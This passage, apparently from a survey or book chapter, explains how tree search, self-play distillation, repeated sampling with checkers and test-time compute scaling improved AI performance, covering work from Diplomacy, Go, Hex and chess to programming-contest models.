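The strongest result against people comes from Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe and give their orders simultaneously. In *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained policy and value networks on 46,148 human games. Their program, SearchBot, used the policy network to propose likely orders for every player, simulated a few turns of play and looked for a set of choices from which no player would gain much by deviating. In 116 anonymous games without negotiation on a Diplomacy website, it scored 26.6%, compared with 14.3% for an average player, and ranked 17th of 901 players.

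In tests against six copies of an older imitation program, the network alone scored 20.2% and SearchBot scored 51.1%. Jacob and colleagues later added an explicit penalty for departing from the human policy. With a strong penalty, their program predicted human orders as well as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much. A weak penalty gave a slightly higher score than no penalty, probably because knowing what the other players are likely to do helps in Diplomacy.

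SearchBot, whose networks were trained only on human play, thus outperformed most of the people on the site its training games came from. It was still not the best player there, and Gray and colleagues saw no improvement from simulating more than three or four rounds of movement ahead.

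## AlphaGo Zero and its successors: training a network on its own search

Allie and SearchBot left their networks' weights unchanged after a search. If a search found a good move that the network had ranked low, the next search in the same position had to find it again. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, kept what its searches found by training its network on the results.

AlphaGo Zero also had no human-derived prior, since its network began with random weights and never trained on a human game. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues list what the program did have from the start: the rules of Go, including how to score a finished game, and the fact that a rotated or reflected board is equivalent to the original.

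### The loop

AlphaGo Zero has one network, which takes a position and gives both a probability $p(a)$ for each move $a$ and a prediction $v$ of the result. Training repeats these steps:

1. The best network so far plays 25,000 games against itself. Before each move it runs 1,600 simulations of AlphaGo's tree search, without the rollouts, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Some random noise in the prior gives every move a chance of being tried.
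2. For each position, the program stores the share of visits $\pi(a)$ that each move received. It draws its first 30 moves at random from these shares and afterwards plays the most visited move.
3. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner, and the program labels every stored position with the result $z$, which is +1 or −1 for the player whose turn it was.
4. Training on positions from the latest 500,000 games moves $p$ towards $\pi$ and $v$ towards $z$.
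5. The new network plays 400 games against the current best, both with search. If it wins more than 55%, it takes over and generates the next games.

Step 4 adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss

$$l=(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi(a)\log p(a)+c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared error of the predicted result. The second is the cross-entropy between the visit shares and the network's probabilities, which is smallest when the two are equal. The third, with $c=10^{-4}$, discourages large weights, which makes the network less likely to memorise particular games.

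### Why the search improves on the network

The loop only works if the visit shares are better than the probabilities the search started from. The formula by Grill, Altché and colleagues gives one reason to expect this. In their approximation, the visit shares maximise the average value of the moves minus a penalty for departing from the prior $P$. Copying the prior exactly would cost no penalty, so the shares that the search actually produces must do at least as well:

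$$\sum_a Q(a)\,\pi(a)\;\ge\;\sum_a Q(a)\,P(a)+\lambda_N\,\mathrm{KL}(P,\pi)\;\ge\;\sum_a Q(a)\,P(a)$$

The new probabilities are therefore never worse than the old ones according to the search's own value estimates $Q$, but they could be worse in reality if those estimates are wrong. The rules of Go limit this problem because every self-play game ends with a winner, and training corrects the value predictions against that result. Near the end of a game, simulations also reach finished positions, which the rules score exactly. The network presumably learns to evaluate late positions first, which then helps it evaluate earlier ones.

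The earlier example with two moves shows how the gains build up. A search of 49 simulations with $c=2$ raised move B's share from 40% to 57%. Suppose training then makes the network's prior equal to those shares, and the cycle repeats with searches of the same size. If the value estimates stay the same, B's share rises to 71%, then 82%, 89% and 93%. Five searches of 49 simulations, with training in between, thus take B slightly further than the single search of 4,900 simulations from the original prior, which reached 92%. After training on the fifth search, the network gives B 93% without any search.

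### Forty days of self-play

The first version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days on 4.9 million games. After 36 hours it was stronger than the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that program 100 games to 0, using 4 TPUs while its opponent used 48.

A second version had a larger network and trained for 40 days on 29 million games. Silver and colleagues rated it in a tournament with five seconds per move:

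| Player | Hardware | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, raw network | | 3055 |
| AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui | 176 GPUs | 3144 |
| AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol | 48 TPUs | 3739 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4 TPUs | 4858 |
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 4 TPUs | 5185 |

The raw network, which plays its most probable move without searching, is rated 89 Elo points below the full program that beat the European champion. By the Elo formula, it should score about 37% against that program. The 2016 policy network, trained on human games and also playing without search, was rated 1517. Distillation, which trains a network to produce directly what search had found, therefore put a great deal of playing strength into the weights. But search still added 2,130 points. By the same formula, the raw network would score about one point in 200,000 games against the same network with search, though the formula is unreliable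 across so large a gap.

AlphaGo Zero's rating of 5,185 was not measured in games against people. The ratings are linked to human strength through the earlier matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, which the researchers included because ratings from self-play alone come out unrealistically high. There is still little doubt that AlphaGo Zero was superhuman, since it rated 1,446 points above the version that beat Lee.

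The team also trained a network of the same design on human games from the KGS server, using the players' moves and results in place of search shares and self-play results. On professional games, this network predicted 54.3% of the moves, compared with 49.0% for the three-day self-play network. The self-play network was better at predicting who won those games, with a mean squared error of 0.177 compared with 0.207. These figures come from the paper's table, but a sentence in its main text reverses this comparison. The self-play program also played much better, beating the human-trained one within its first 24 hours of training.

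At that point it had not yet overtaken the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. So a modern network trained only on human games was presumably weaker than that version too, even with what appears to have been the same search. This is a closer test of search on a human-derived prior than the 2016 ratings, and it again suggests that a search of this size wasn't enough to reach the very top.

AlphaGo Master used the same training method and network design as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and used hand-designed inputs and rollouts. It won all 60 of its online games against top professionals in January 2017. AlphaGo Zero then beat it by 89 games to 11. Human data was therefore unnecessary for superhuman Go, but it is harder to tell whether it did any harm, since the two programs differed in other ways too.

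AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, and later preferred previously unknown variations. It learned ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early, only late in its training.

### Expert iteration and amplification

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) independently developed the same loop, which they called expert iteration, in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. A fast network, the "apprentice", learns to imitate a slow tree search, the "expert". The improved apprentice then guides the search, which makes the expert stronger. They tested the method in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board with an unbroken chain of stones.

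Their experiments show one turn of the loop clearly. They first trained a network to imitate a plain tree search with 10,000 simulations per move. Without any search, the network then won 87 of 162 games against that search, so distillation caused no measurable loss of playing strength in this case. When the same network guided a new search, that search beat the original in 97% of games. With twice as many simulations and no network, the plain search would have won only 56% of games against the original.

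Anthony and colleagues also trained one apprentice network to predict the move the search chose and another to predict the visit shares, as in AlphaGo Zero. The two predicted the chosen move about equally well, but the one trained on visit shares was about 50 Elo stronger. It could learn from the shares which moves were nearly as good as each other, and confusing such moves does little harm.

"Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search" notes that in one round, an apprentice network can improve only up to the level of its search-based expert, and it may not close the whole gap. But the next expert builds on the improved apprentice, which raises the limit, and later apprentices without search comfortably beat experts from earlier in training. The final program, trained from scratch, won 75% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former computer Hex champion, with both programs using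 10,000 search iterations per move.

In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2017) described this as an example of a more general method. He called the search step amplification because it runs a weak policy many times to reach a better decision than a single run would give. The second step, now usually called distillation, trains the policy to reach that decision in a single run. As the policy improves, amplification produces better decisions, which become the new training targets. Outside games, the policy might be a question-answering system that amplification uses first to split a question into parts and then to answer each part.

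Christiano's interest was in safety. If amplification could make a system more capable without changing what it was trying to do, repeating the loop might produce a powerful system that was still aligned with its users. Christiano did not think tree search towards a simple real-world goal would preserve that alignment, but hoped that letting a well-meaning system think for longer might. A reader objected under the post that Go has an advantage because every game has a winner, however badly both sides play. This difference is serious because, without an outside result, a system could train itself on answers that its own judgement wrongly prefers, and the inequality above would not reveal the error.

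### An exchange rate in Hex

If training can store the results of search, developers can choose how much compute to use for each. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much of one can replace the other in the game of Hex. Jones trained about 200 models with AlphaZero, the general version of AlphaGo Zero's method, on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9. The networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons each. On the largest board, Jones then varied the search during play from 1 to 512 nodes, or positions in the search tree.

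With ten times as much training compute, a program needed only about one-fifteenth as much search to play equally well. At that rate, matching a 512-node search without searching takes about 200 times as much training compute. Training happens once, while search runs on every move, so heavier training makes sense for a program that will play many games. Jones had expected that gaining strength in a single game would take much less compute through search than through training, since search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play across all positions.

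For each trained network, strength followed an S-shaped curve as the search grew, eventually levelling off. Past that point, a better network helps more than a larger search. AlphaGo's gains from extra hardware shrank in a similar way.

Jones also found that a player with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of the games, and offered a toy model to explain it. Suppose each player draws one random number per unit of compute, and whoever has the highest number wins. If one player draws $n$ numbers and the other $2n$, each of the $3n$ numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so the second player wins with probability 2/3. In general, $k$ times the compute wins with probability

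$$\frac{k}{k+1}$$

In Elo terms that is 400 points for every tenfold increase. The measured slope for training compute was about 500 points, which means a player with twice the training compute wins about 70% of games, so the model's fit is good but not exact. The model would make sense if playing Hex amounted to choosing the best strategy from a pool that grows with compute. Jones says the match could be a coincidence.

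These results come from one game, on boards small enough for MoHex to play perfectly, and the exchange rate may be quite different elsewhere. *CHSM8* (2026) does report the same kind of substitution in chess. A model called ChessLFM gains about 310 Elo from its own search but takes 30 times as long per move. Two of the study's new models, using a single pass through the network, still scored 50 to 70 points higher than ChessLFM with search.

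### Chess without search

Several groups have tried to train a network to reproduce as much of a chess engine's search as possible without searching itself. Because these networks learned from engine evaluations or searches, not from human judgements of which moves are good, their strength isn't evidence that a human-derived prior can exceed human level.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, took positions, but not the players' choices of move, from 10 million human games on Lichess. Stockfish 16 spent 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move, producing 15.3 billion evaluations that would have taken one processor more than 24 years. The researchers then trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict these values. To play, the transformer evaluates every legal move and chooses the one it rates highest,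 without looking at the opponent's replies.

The largest version, with 270 million parameters, reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against people but only 2299 against other programs. Stockfish, given the same 50 milliseconds per move as for the training data, reached 2713 against programs, a lead that corresponds to an expected score of about 92%. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the network rated lower against programs because people resign lost games while programs play on, because programs punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and because the two groups' ratings may not be comparable. When the network's top five moves all seemed almost certain to win, the researchers let Stockfish choose among them, because the network could otherwise move back and forth without finishing the game.

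In the same study, a search of 400 simulations raised the rating of AlphaZero's policy network from 1777 to 2470. It raised the rating of the policy network in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same method, from 2292 to 2858. Even a network trained on a huge number of searches plays much better when it can search.

Monroe and colleagues, whose Maia-3 predicts human moves, also trained a network of the same design on Leela's self-play searches. Playing the move it rated most probable, this network scored 2374 on a scale where Ruoss and colleagues' network scored 2299, and it used less than a fiftieth as much computation per move as theirs.

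In August 2026, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski tried to improve this network further in *Beyond Search-Imitation*. They argue that imitating search isn't quite the right training for a player that can't search. A move may be good only if the player can calculate what follows, and a player without search reaches different positions from those in the training games. They therefore let the network play itself without search and trained it on the results, with a penalty for dropping moves that the original network rated as promising.

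The gains were small. The best version rated about 17 ± 8 Elo above the original, and Miłosz and colleagues warn that picking the best of many versions probably exaggerates even that. Accuracy on chess puzzles rose from 93.9% to about 94.9%. The original network had ranked the solution second in 71% of the puzzles it failed, and the improvement came from moving such solutions into first place. Training recovered no solutions to which the original network gave a probability below about 5%. The researchers' penalty preserves promising moves but doesn't help the network discover moves it has almost ruled out.

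The researchers also trained a version on puzzles alone. It solved 96.8% of them but was about 258 Elo weaker in games, so puzzle scores are a poor guide to playing strength. They avoid the word "grandmaster" for any of these networks because the ratings come from fast online games or matches between programs, and nobody has tested the networks at the slow time limits of serious tournaments.

### Search outside the model and in its text

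A program can run a search and call a language model at each step, or the model can write out the search itself as part of its answer. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) tested both methods in chess with a 2.7-billion-parameter model. The model had trained on games in text form, with move values from Stockfish, and had learned no ordinary language.

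In external search, a program ran Monte Carlo tree search while the model proposed moves, evaluated them and worked out the position after each one. No chess engine supplied the rules. More simulations gave higher ratings:

| Simulations per move | Estimated Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 2923 |
| 100 | 2988 |
| 250 | 3088 |
| 500 | 3131 |
| 1,000 | 3157 |
| 2,000 | 3209 |

All of this gain came from search, since the weights stayed the same. From 250 simulations upwards, each doubling added between 26 and 52 points, and the last doubling added the most. The absolute figures are less reliable because the researchers estimated them from Stockfish's blitz ratings, although the model with search would have been too slow to play blitz.

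To teach the model internal search, Schultz and colleagues trained it further on search trees written as text, using positions that Stockfish had evaluated. Each example listed promising moves, the replies to them and the values passed back up the tree. The model learned to write such a tree in a single answer and then choose a move. On about 6,000 test positions, it produced a tree of the requested shape 99.6% of the time.

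The model played better when the researchers asked for wider and deeper trees, which made its answers longer. In one example, its first choice was a plausible move that did not win. After writing out its three best moves and the replies to each, it switched to a capture that was the only winning move. The model had learned to use extra text to correct its first choice, but it learned this from examples that Stockfish, a superhuman engine, had evaluated. Ordinary conversation has no equivalent engine, and Schultz and colleagues leave open how to build a good evaluator for it.

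## Repeated sampling with a checker in code and mathematics

Code and mathematics come closer than ordinary conversation to having such an evaluator, because a computer can run a program on test cases or check a formal proof. The simplest way to use such a checker is repeated sampling, where a model answers the same problem many times, the checker tests every answer, and the system submits one that passes. The model's weights stay fixed, and only finished answers are evaluated.

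In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled up to 10,000 independent attempts per problem in school mathematics, competition mathematics, formal proofs and programming contests. They sampled up to 250 attempts per problem on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues from GitHub. Their main measure was coverage, the share of problems for which at least one attempt is correct.

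Coverage rose steadily on all five tasks. On SWE-bench Lite, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time, which combined GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 43%. Some small models gained more in relative terms. Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of contest problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000.

The 56% somewhat overstates how well the method would work in practice, because an issue counted as solved if any of the 250 attempts passed the benchmark's grading tests. A programmer with a new bug usually doesn't have those tests. The tests were also unreliable for 11.3% of the issues, where the same solution could pass on one run and fail on another, although leaving those issues out gave similar results.

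These scores are now mostly of historical interest because single attempts have improved so much. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheap model from the same company, solved 99 of 100 programming-contest problems with one attempt each. That is a different benchmark, but extra samples could solve at most one more problem on it.

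### Why coverage rises slowly

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. All $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If $p$ is 1%, at least one of a hundred attempts will succeed 63% of the time, and at least one of five hundred will succeed 99.3% of the time. For any single problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. But Brown and colleagues saw much slower progress over whole benchmarks, where coverage often grew by about the same number of percentage points each time they multiplied the number of samples by ten.

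Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained the difference. A benchmark mixes easy problems with very hard ones, and the hard ones dominate what is left after many attempts. Imagine a benchmark with equal numbers of problems that a model solves 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% of the time:

| Attempts per problem | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
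|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 3% | 19% | 43% | 68% | 91% |

From ten attempts onwards, each tenfold increase raises coverage by roughly 25 percentage points, because the extra attempts mostly solve one more group of problems.

More generally, let $f(p)$ describe how common each success probability is. The share of problems still unsolved after $k$ attempts is

$$U(k)=\int_0^1 (1-p)^k f(p)\,dp$$

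If every success probability from 0 to 1 is equally common, the integral is $1/(k+1)$. Nine attempts then leave 10% of the problems unsolved and 99 attempts leave 1%, so dividing the failures by ten always takes about ten times as many attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that if $f(p)$ behaves like $C\,p^{b-1}$ near zero, then for large $k$

$$U(k)\approx C\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b}$$

where $\Gamma(b)$ is a constant that depends only on $b$. This is a power law, and they showed that under mild conditions it can arise only from a distribution of this kind. A smaller $b$ means more problems that the model almost never solves, and a flatter curve.

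The data fit this explanation. On 128 competition mathematics problems, each problem followed its own exponential curve, while the average followed a power law. The same pattern appears when people repeatedly try to get a chatbot to break its safety rules, except with one small Llama model, which eventually broke them on every prompt. That model had no group of very hard prompts, and the attackers' success rate rose faster than any power law.

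Schaeffer and colleagues also forecast the curve from the distribution of single-attempt success rates. On synthetic data, this took a hundred to ten thousand times less computation than the usual method. But if a model fails a problem 10,000 times, its success probability might be one in 100,000 or zero. The forecast relies on an assumed distribution for such low probabilities, so it can't show that the model would eventually solve any particular problem.

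### Choosing one attempt

Coverage counts a problem as solved even if nobody can tell which attempt is right. A user needs one answer, and the chance that it is correct is

$$P(\text{correct})=P(\text{some attempt is correct})\times P(\text{choose a correct one}\mid\text{some attempt is correct})$$

The second factor is 1 with a perfect checker but can be low without one. When Brown and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct competition mathematics problems, coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. They tried three ways of choosing the final answer. The one that improved most over that range raised the share of problems answered correctly from 40.5% to 41.4%, so its second factor fell from about 49% to 42%.

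Majority voting submits the most common final answer. As the number of samples grows, the vote converges on the model's most probable answer. If the correct answer has a probability of 30% and one wrong answer has 40%, a single attempt is right 30% of the time, but a vote among thousands is almost certainly wrong. In Brown and colleagues' experiments, voting stopped improving at around 100 samples. Further samples still raised coverage by including correct answers to previously unsolved problems, but those answers were too rare to win a vote.

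A reward model is a neural network trained to score answers, and in principle it can pick out a correct answer that appears only once. With the reward model Brown and colleagues used, performance also levelled off at around 100 samples, presumably because larger pools also contain more wrong answers that the model scores too highly. A language model can also read and judge the candidates, which uses extra tokens. Hariri and colleagues note that such judges can favour answers that are longer or in a particular position in the list.

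The samples seem to contain soundly reasoned solutions that a better selector could find. Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of thought that had led Llama to correct answers in school mathematics, and over 90% of them followed valid steps. They did not check the weakest models in the same way. The tiny Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57% coverage on competition mathematics with 10,000 samples, but many of those problems have short numerical answers, so some of this gain probably came from lucky guesses.

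### Tests that pass wrong programs

Program tests avoid the problem with voting, because one correct program among 10,000 is enough if the tests identify it. But tests cover only some inputs, so a wrong program can pass them all.

Suppose each attempt is correct with probability $p$, and is wrong but passes the tests with probability $f$. If correct programs always pass and the system submits the first program that passes, it is right with probability

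$$\frac{p}{p+f}$$

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula, so if $p$ is 10% and $f$ is 5%, the submitted program is correct two thirds of the time no matter how many attempts are made. A stronger model that is right 70% of the time on its first attempt will always do better.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan looked for this ceiling in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), using two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They took programs that had passed the original tests and ran them on much larger sets of hidden tests. Weaker models' passing programs failed the hidden tests more often, and several of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. In one task, the program had to return the positive numbers in a list. One wrong solution turned decimals into whole numbers but passed the original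 tests because they contained only whole numbers.

Extra attempts can also make the average result worse. A model solves the easy tasks in its first few attempts, so later attempts go to tasks where correct programs are rare and wrong ones that pass the checker are relatively common. If a wrong program does $c$ times as much harm as a correct one does good, submitting a program is worthwhile only if its chance of being correct exceeds $c/(1+c)$, which is 80% for $c=4$. At that value of $c$, Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models they compared, even if computation was free.

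Most of this effect came from a subset of tasks with poor tests. A proof checker that never accepts an invalid proof has no such ceiling. Tests can also reject correct programs. Brown and colleagues found that 35 of 122 contest problems had tests that failed at least one solution listed as correct. These rejections waste attempts, but a system can keep sampling until a correct program passes, unless the tests reject every correct program it could write.

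### Verification during training

*Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) argues that checking becomes more important as the token budget grows. The result covers how developers train a model to use a budget of $H$ tokens, as well as how the model searches afterwards. One approach trains the model to copy $n$ successful expert solutions, which may include long searches and backtracking. The other marks $n$ of the model's own attempts right or wrong and uses the marks to guide reinforcement learning or search.

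In this setting, a model scores nothing until it reaches a correct solution, then scores one point for every token left in the budget $H$, so faster solutions score higher. In the worst case, copying provably falls short of the best expert by an amount of order $H/\sqrt n$, while a simple method using marks falls short by at most order $H/n$. If $n$ grows in proportion to $H$, the shortfall from copying grows like $\sqrt H$, doubling when the budget quadruples, while the other stays bounded. These shortfalls are measured in points, so they don't directly give the difference in the percentage of problems solved.

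This is because correct solutions vary a lot. A model that copies them has to learn both direct and roundabout ones, whereas marks for speed and correctness show which of its own attempts to favour. The proof therefore assumes that the untrained model's solutions vary and that the model has a reasonable chance of producing attempts clearly better than its average. In a toy experiment, GPT-2 had to include a hidden sequence of five tokens in its output. Reinforcement learning stayed close to the expert as the budget grew, while copying fell behind. Copying did better when the original model's outputs varied little. So even here, verification works by finding good solutions that the model already produces some of the time.

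### Replacing a larger model

The claim that inference-time compute can replace model size comes from *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024), though Jones had earlier found a similar trade-off in Hex. Snell and colleagues tested a version of Google's PaLM 2 on high-school competition mathematics. They first had to train the model further, because existing models were poor at correcting and checking their own answers. They trained one version to revise wrong answers and another to score each step of a solution.

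Repeatedly revising one answer worked best on easy questions, while harder questions needed a mixture of revisions and fresh attempts. Choosing the method by difficulty matched ordinary best-of-$n$ sampling with as little as a quarter of the computation. Revising was risky without a selector, because the model turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones.

Snell and colleagues then compared this model with one about 14 times larger that answered once, keeping the total computation for training and use equal. A model with $M$ times as many parameters costs about $M$ times as much both to train and to run. If developers keep the small model and spend the savings on inference, they can multiply its inference computation by

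$$M+3\,\frac{D_{\text{train}}}{D_{\text{use}}}\,(M-1)$$

where $D_{\text{train}}$ is the number of training tokens and $D_{\text{use}}$ is the number of tokens the model would otherwise generate in use. With $M=14$, the multiplier is about 258 if use amounts to 0.16 times the training tokens, but only about 16 if it amounts to 22 times. Extra inference is therefore a better deal for a model that will answer few questions.

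On easy and medium questions, the small model with more inference often beat the larger one. On the hardest questions, extra inference helped very little, and a larger model was a better use of compute. The comparison did not count the compute used to estimate each question's difficulty, which took 2,048 samples per question.

*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reported that a model with one billion parameters could beat one with 405 billion on a set of 500 competition problems. But the best method again depended on the model, the reward model and the difficulty of the problem. The reward model is also trained, so a small model that relies on one benefits from more than its own training. Snell (2026) still concludes in *Moving Computation From Pretraining to Test-time* that computation during pretraining and computation at inference aren't quite interchangeable. Long inference makes users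 wait, and a model that handles each question separately repeats work on related questions.

### Five cheaper models against Claude Opus 5.5

Yang and colleagues tested both selection and replacement on current models in October 2026. They fixed the set of 350 tasks before evaluating any model on them, and counted the dollar cost of every call, including calls to judge answers. Five cheaper models (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Qwen3-Next-80B, GLM-5, GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax M2.5) could use up to four times the token allowance of a single answer. Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger and more expensive model, answered each task once. In mathematics and programming, a single answer could contain about 131,000 tokens, so the extra attempts were in addition to long reasoning.

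In programming, each cheaper model wrote three programs per problem, then read all three and chose one. The researchers saved the programs and tried other selection rules on them:

| Rule, applied to the same programs | Correct out of 500 |
|---|---|
| The same model judges | 376 |
| The model judges, but the first non-empty program is used if it gives no usable choice | 437 |
| The program that passes the most public examples | 453 |
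| Any program is correct (the maximum possible) | 457 |

The five models had solved 419 with a single attempt, so writing three programs and judging them did worse than writing one. The judging procedure lost 81 cases in which a correct program existed, 64 of them because it produced no valid choice. In the 98 cases with both correct and incorrect programs, the judge submitted a correct one 61 times, or 78 with the fallback, compared with 94 when the public examples were used to choose. Using the examples also cut API costs by 12% to 49%, because it needed no judging calls.

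Although a few public examples are a weak test, choosing programs with them came within four submissions of the maximum, partly because all the available programs were correct in 359 cases. This fits Stroebl and colleagues' finding that stronger models write fewer wrong programs that pass the tests.

Mathematics had no such tests. On 292 complete sets of three answers, judging with a fallback gave 186 correct submissions and voting gave 182, a difference small enough to be chance. At least one answer was correct in 209 of the sets, and each method submitted a correct answer for almost nine in ten of those. Voting cost 12% to 21% less.

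The other two groups were command-line tasks and workflows in simulated apps. An agent can't simply discard a bad attempt at these, because its actions may already have changed something. The models therefore compared several plans and carried out only one. This did not help on average, but many runs ended before the model carried out any plan. MiniMax failed at the planning or selection stage in 159 of 160 workflows, so its results are weak evidence about whether comparing plans helps. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash instead paused every two steps to review its work, it completed 55 workflows, down from 78.

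Flash was the best of the cheaper models in every group, or tied for best:

| Tasks | Flash, one attempt | Flash, best result with extra computation | Opus 5.5, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (60) | 46 | 52 | 57 |
| Programming (100) | 99 | 99 | 93 |
| App workflows (160) | 78 | 82 | 148 |
| Command line (30) | 3 | 3 | 13 |

Outside programming, none of the tested configurations of the cheaper models matched Opus. In mathematics, Flash with extra computation also cost more than Opus at peak prices. It got 52 answers right at $0.176 per problem, while Opus got 57 right at $0.103. At half price, Flash was slightly cheaper than Opus.

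In programming, Flash matched Opus without extra attempts. With two attempts and the public examples, GPT-OSS solved 97 problems and seemed to overtake Opus. But six of Opus's seven failures were programs that used numpy, a common mathematics library missing from the grading environment. With numpy installed, Opus also solved 99.

Yang and colleagues ran each configuration only once per task and used at most three candidate answers, so their results don't show the effect of drawing thousands of samples.

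### How far sampling can go beyond people

None of these studies gave people the same tasks under the same conditions, so they don't measure performance against humans. Programmers had also already fixed the GitHub issues, and people had written solutions to the contest problems. A model that gets at least one correct answer in 10,000 attempts on 98% of a set of competition problems may still be a much weaker mathematician than the people who wrote the problems.

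Sampling mostly recovered abilities already present in the prior. Choosing among $n$ complete answers can raise the probability of any answer by at most a factor of $n$, which helps little if the prior is very low. All the Pythia models Brown and colleagues tested failed every contest problem, even with 10,000 attempts at each. If a model solves a problem once in a million attempts, it needs about 700,000 attempts for an even chance of success. AlphaGo could get further from its prior because it evaluated positions along the way and concentrated on the promising ones.

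However, the formula for coverage doesn't depend on whether anyone has solved the problem before. If a model had a one in 10,000 chance of writing a proof that no mathematician had found, 30,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of producing it at least once, and a reliable proof checker would identify it. Whether repeated sampling can go beyond what people have produced depends on whether models have a high enough chance of writing such proofs, which benchmarks made of solved problems can't show.

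## OpenAI's programming-contest models: from hand-built search to learned reasoning

Programming contests use new problems and grade people and AI systems with the same tests, so they allow a comparison with humans that most benchmarks don't. In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI used them to compare a system whose developers built search around the model with one whose model learned to search within its own chain of thought.

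### Ten thousand programs and fifty submissions

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a contest for high-school students. Over two five-hour days, contestants get six problems, each worth up to 100 points. Each problem has several subtasks with easier or harder input limits, so a correct but slow program can still earn some points. Contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem and keep their best result on each subtask.

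OpenAI entered the 2024 contest with o1-ioi, a version of its first reasoning model, o1, that had received more reinforcement learning on programming. Its developers designed the search around the model by hand:

1. The system treated each subtask as a separate problem and sampled 10,000 programs for it.
2. The model wrote generators that produced 256 random test inputs, and validators that checked whether an input obeyed the subtask's limits. The system kept an input if at least 75% of the validators accepted it.
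3. The system ran every candidate program on these inputs and grouped the programs whose outputs all matched.
4. It ranked the groups with a learned scoring function, the public examples and the model's own tests.
5. It submitted the top program from the top group, taking turns among the subtasks and starting with the hardest. Each submission lowered its group's rank.

The grouping saved submissions, because fifty copies of the same mistake counted as one candidate. It also let the system use early successes. Once a program had solved an easy subtask, the system discarded any candidate for a harder subtask if its outputs differed from that program's on the easy inputs.

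| System | Submissions per problem | How the system chose them | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | 50 | at random (average) | 156 |
| o1-ioi | 50 | hand-built selection | 213 |
| o1-ioi | 10,000 | no selection | 362.14 |
| o3 | 50 | longest reasoning | 395.64 |

The official score of 213 put o1-ioi in the 49th percentile of contestants, while a gold medal required about 360 points. The model had written programs good enough for gold, but the system couldn't pick them out. Hand-built selection closed only a little over a quarter of the gap between the score from random choice and the score from submitting everything.

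OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, a successor trained with much more reinforcement learning. For each problem, OpenAI gave o3 the full statement, sampled 1,024 programs, and submitted the 50 on which o3 had spent the most computation. This crude rule was enough for gold, which OpenAI credits to methods o3 had learned in training, such as writing a slow but simple program and comparing its outputs with those of a faster one.

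### How much searching o3 still did

The ratings from Codeforces, a contest website that uses a scale similar to Elo, tell much the same story. OpenAI estimated them by simulating 12 contests held after the models' training data ended:

| System | Codeforces rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, not a reasoning model | 808 | 11th |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62nd |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi | 1807 | 93rd |
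| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail public tests | 2092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi, full selection | 2214 | 98th |
| o3 | 2724 | 99.8th |

The three o1-ioi rows use the same weights, so selection added 407 points, and the simplest filter accounted for 285 of them. The gain from o1-ioi to o3 is harder to interpret because the weights also changed.

The o3 results also depended on a learned scoring function, which ranked the 1,162 programs o3 wrote for each problem to choose up to ten submissions. The appendix of *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* lists how many of the programs were correct for each of 102 problems, so we can estimate how much the ranking helped. Submitting one random program per problem would solve about 46 of the 102, and submitting ten random programs would solve about 62. The ten highest-ranked programs solved 73. o3 wrote at least one correct program for 79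 of the problems. On one problem, only 6 of the 1,162 programs were correct, and the scoring function ranked one of them first.

o3 thus needed less apparatus than o1-ioi. OpenAI had dropped most of the hand-written rules but kept the sampling and the selection, so o3's rating of 2724 reflects more than a single attempt at each problem.

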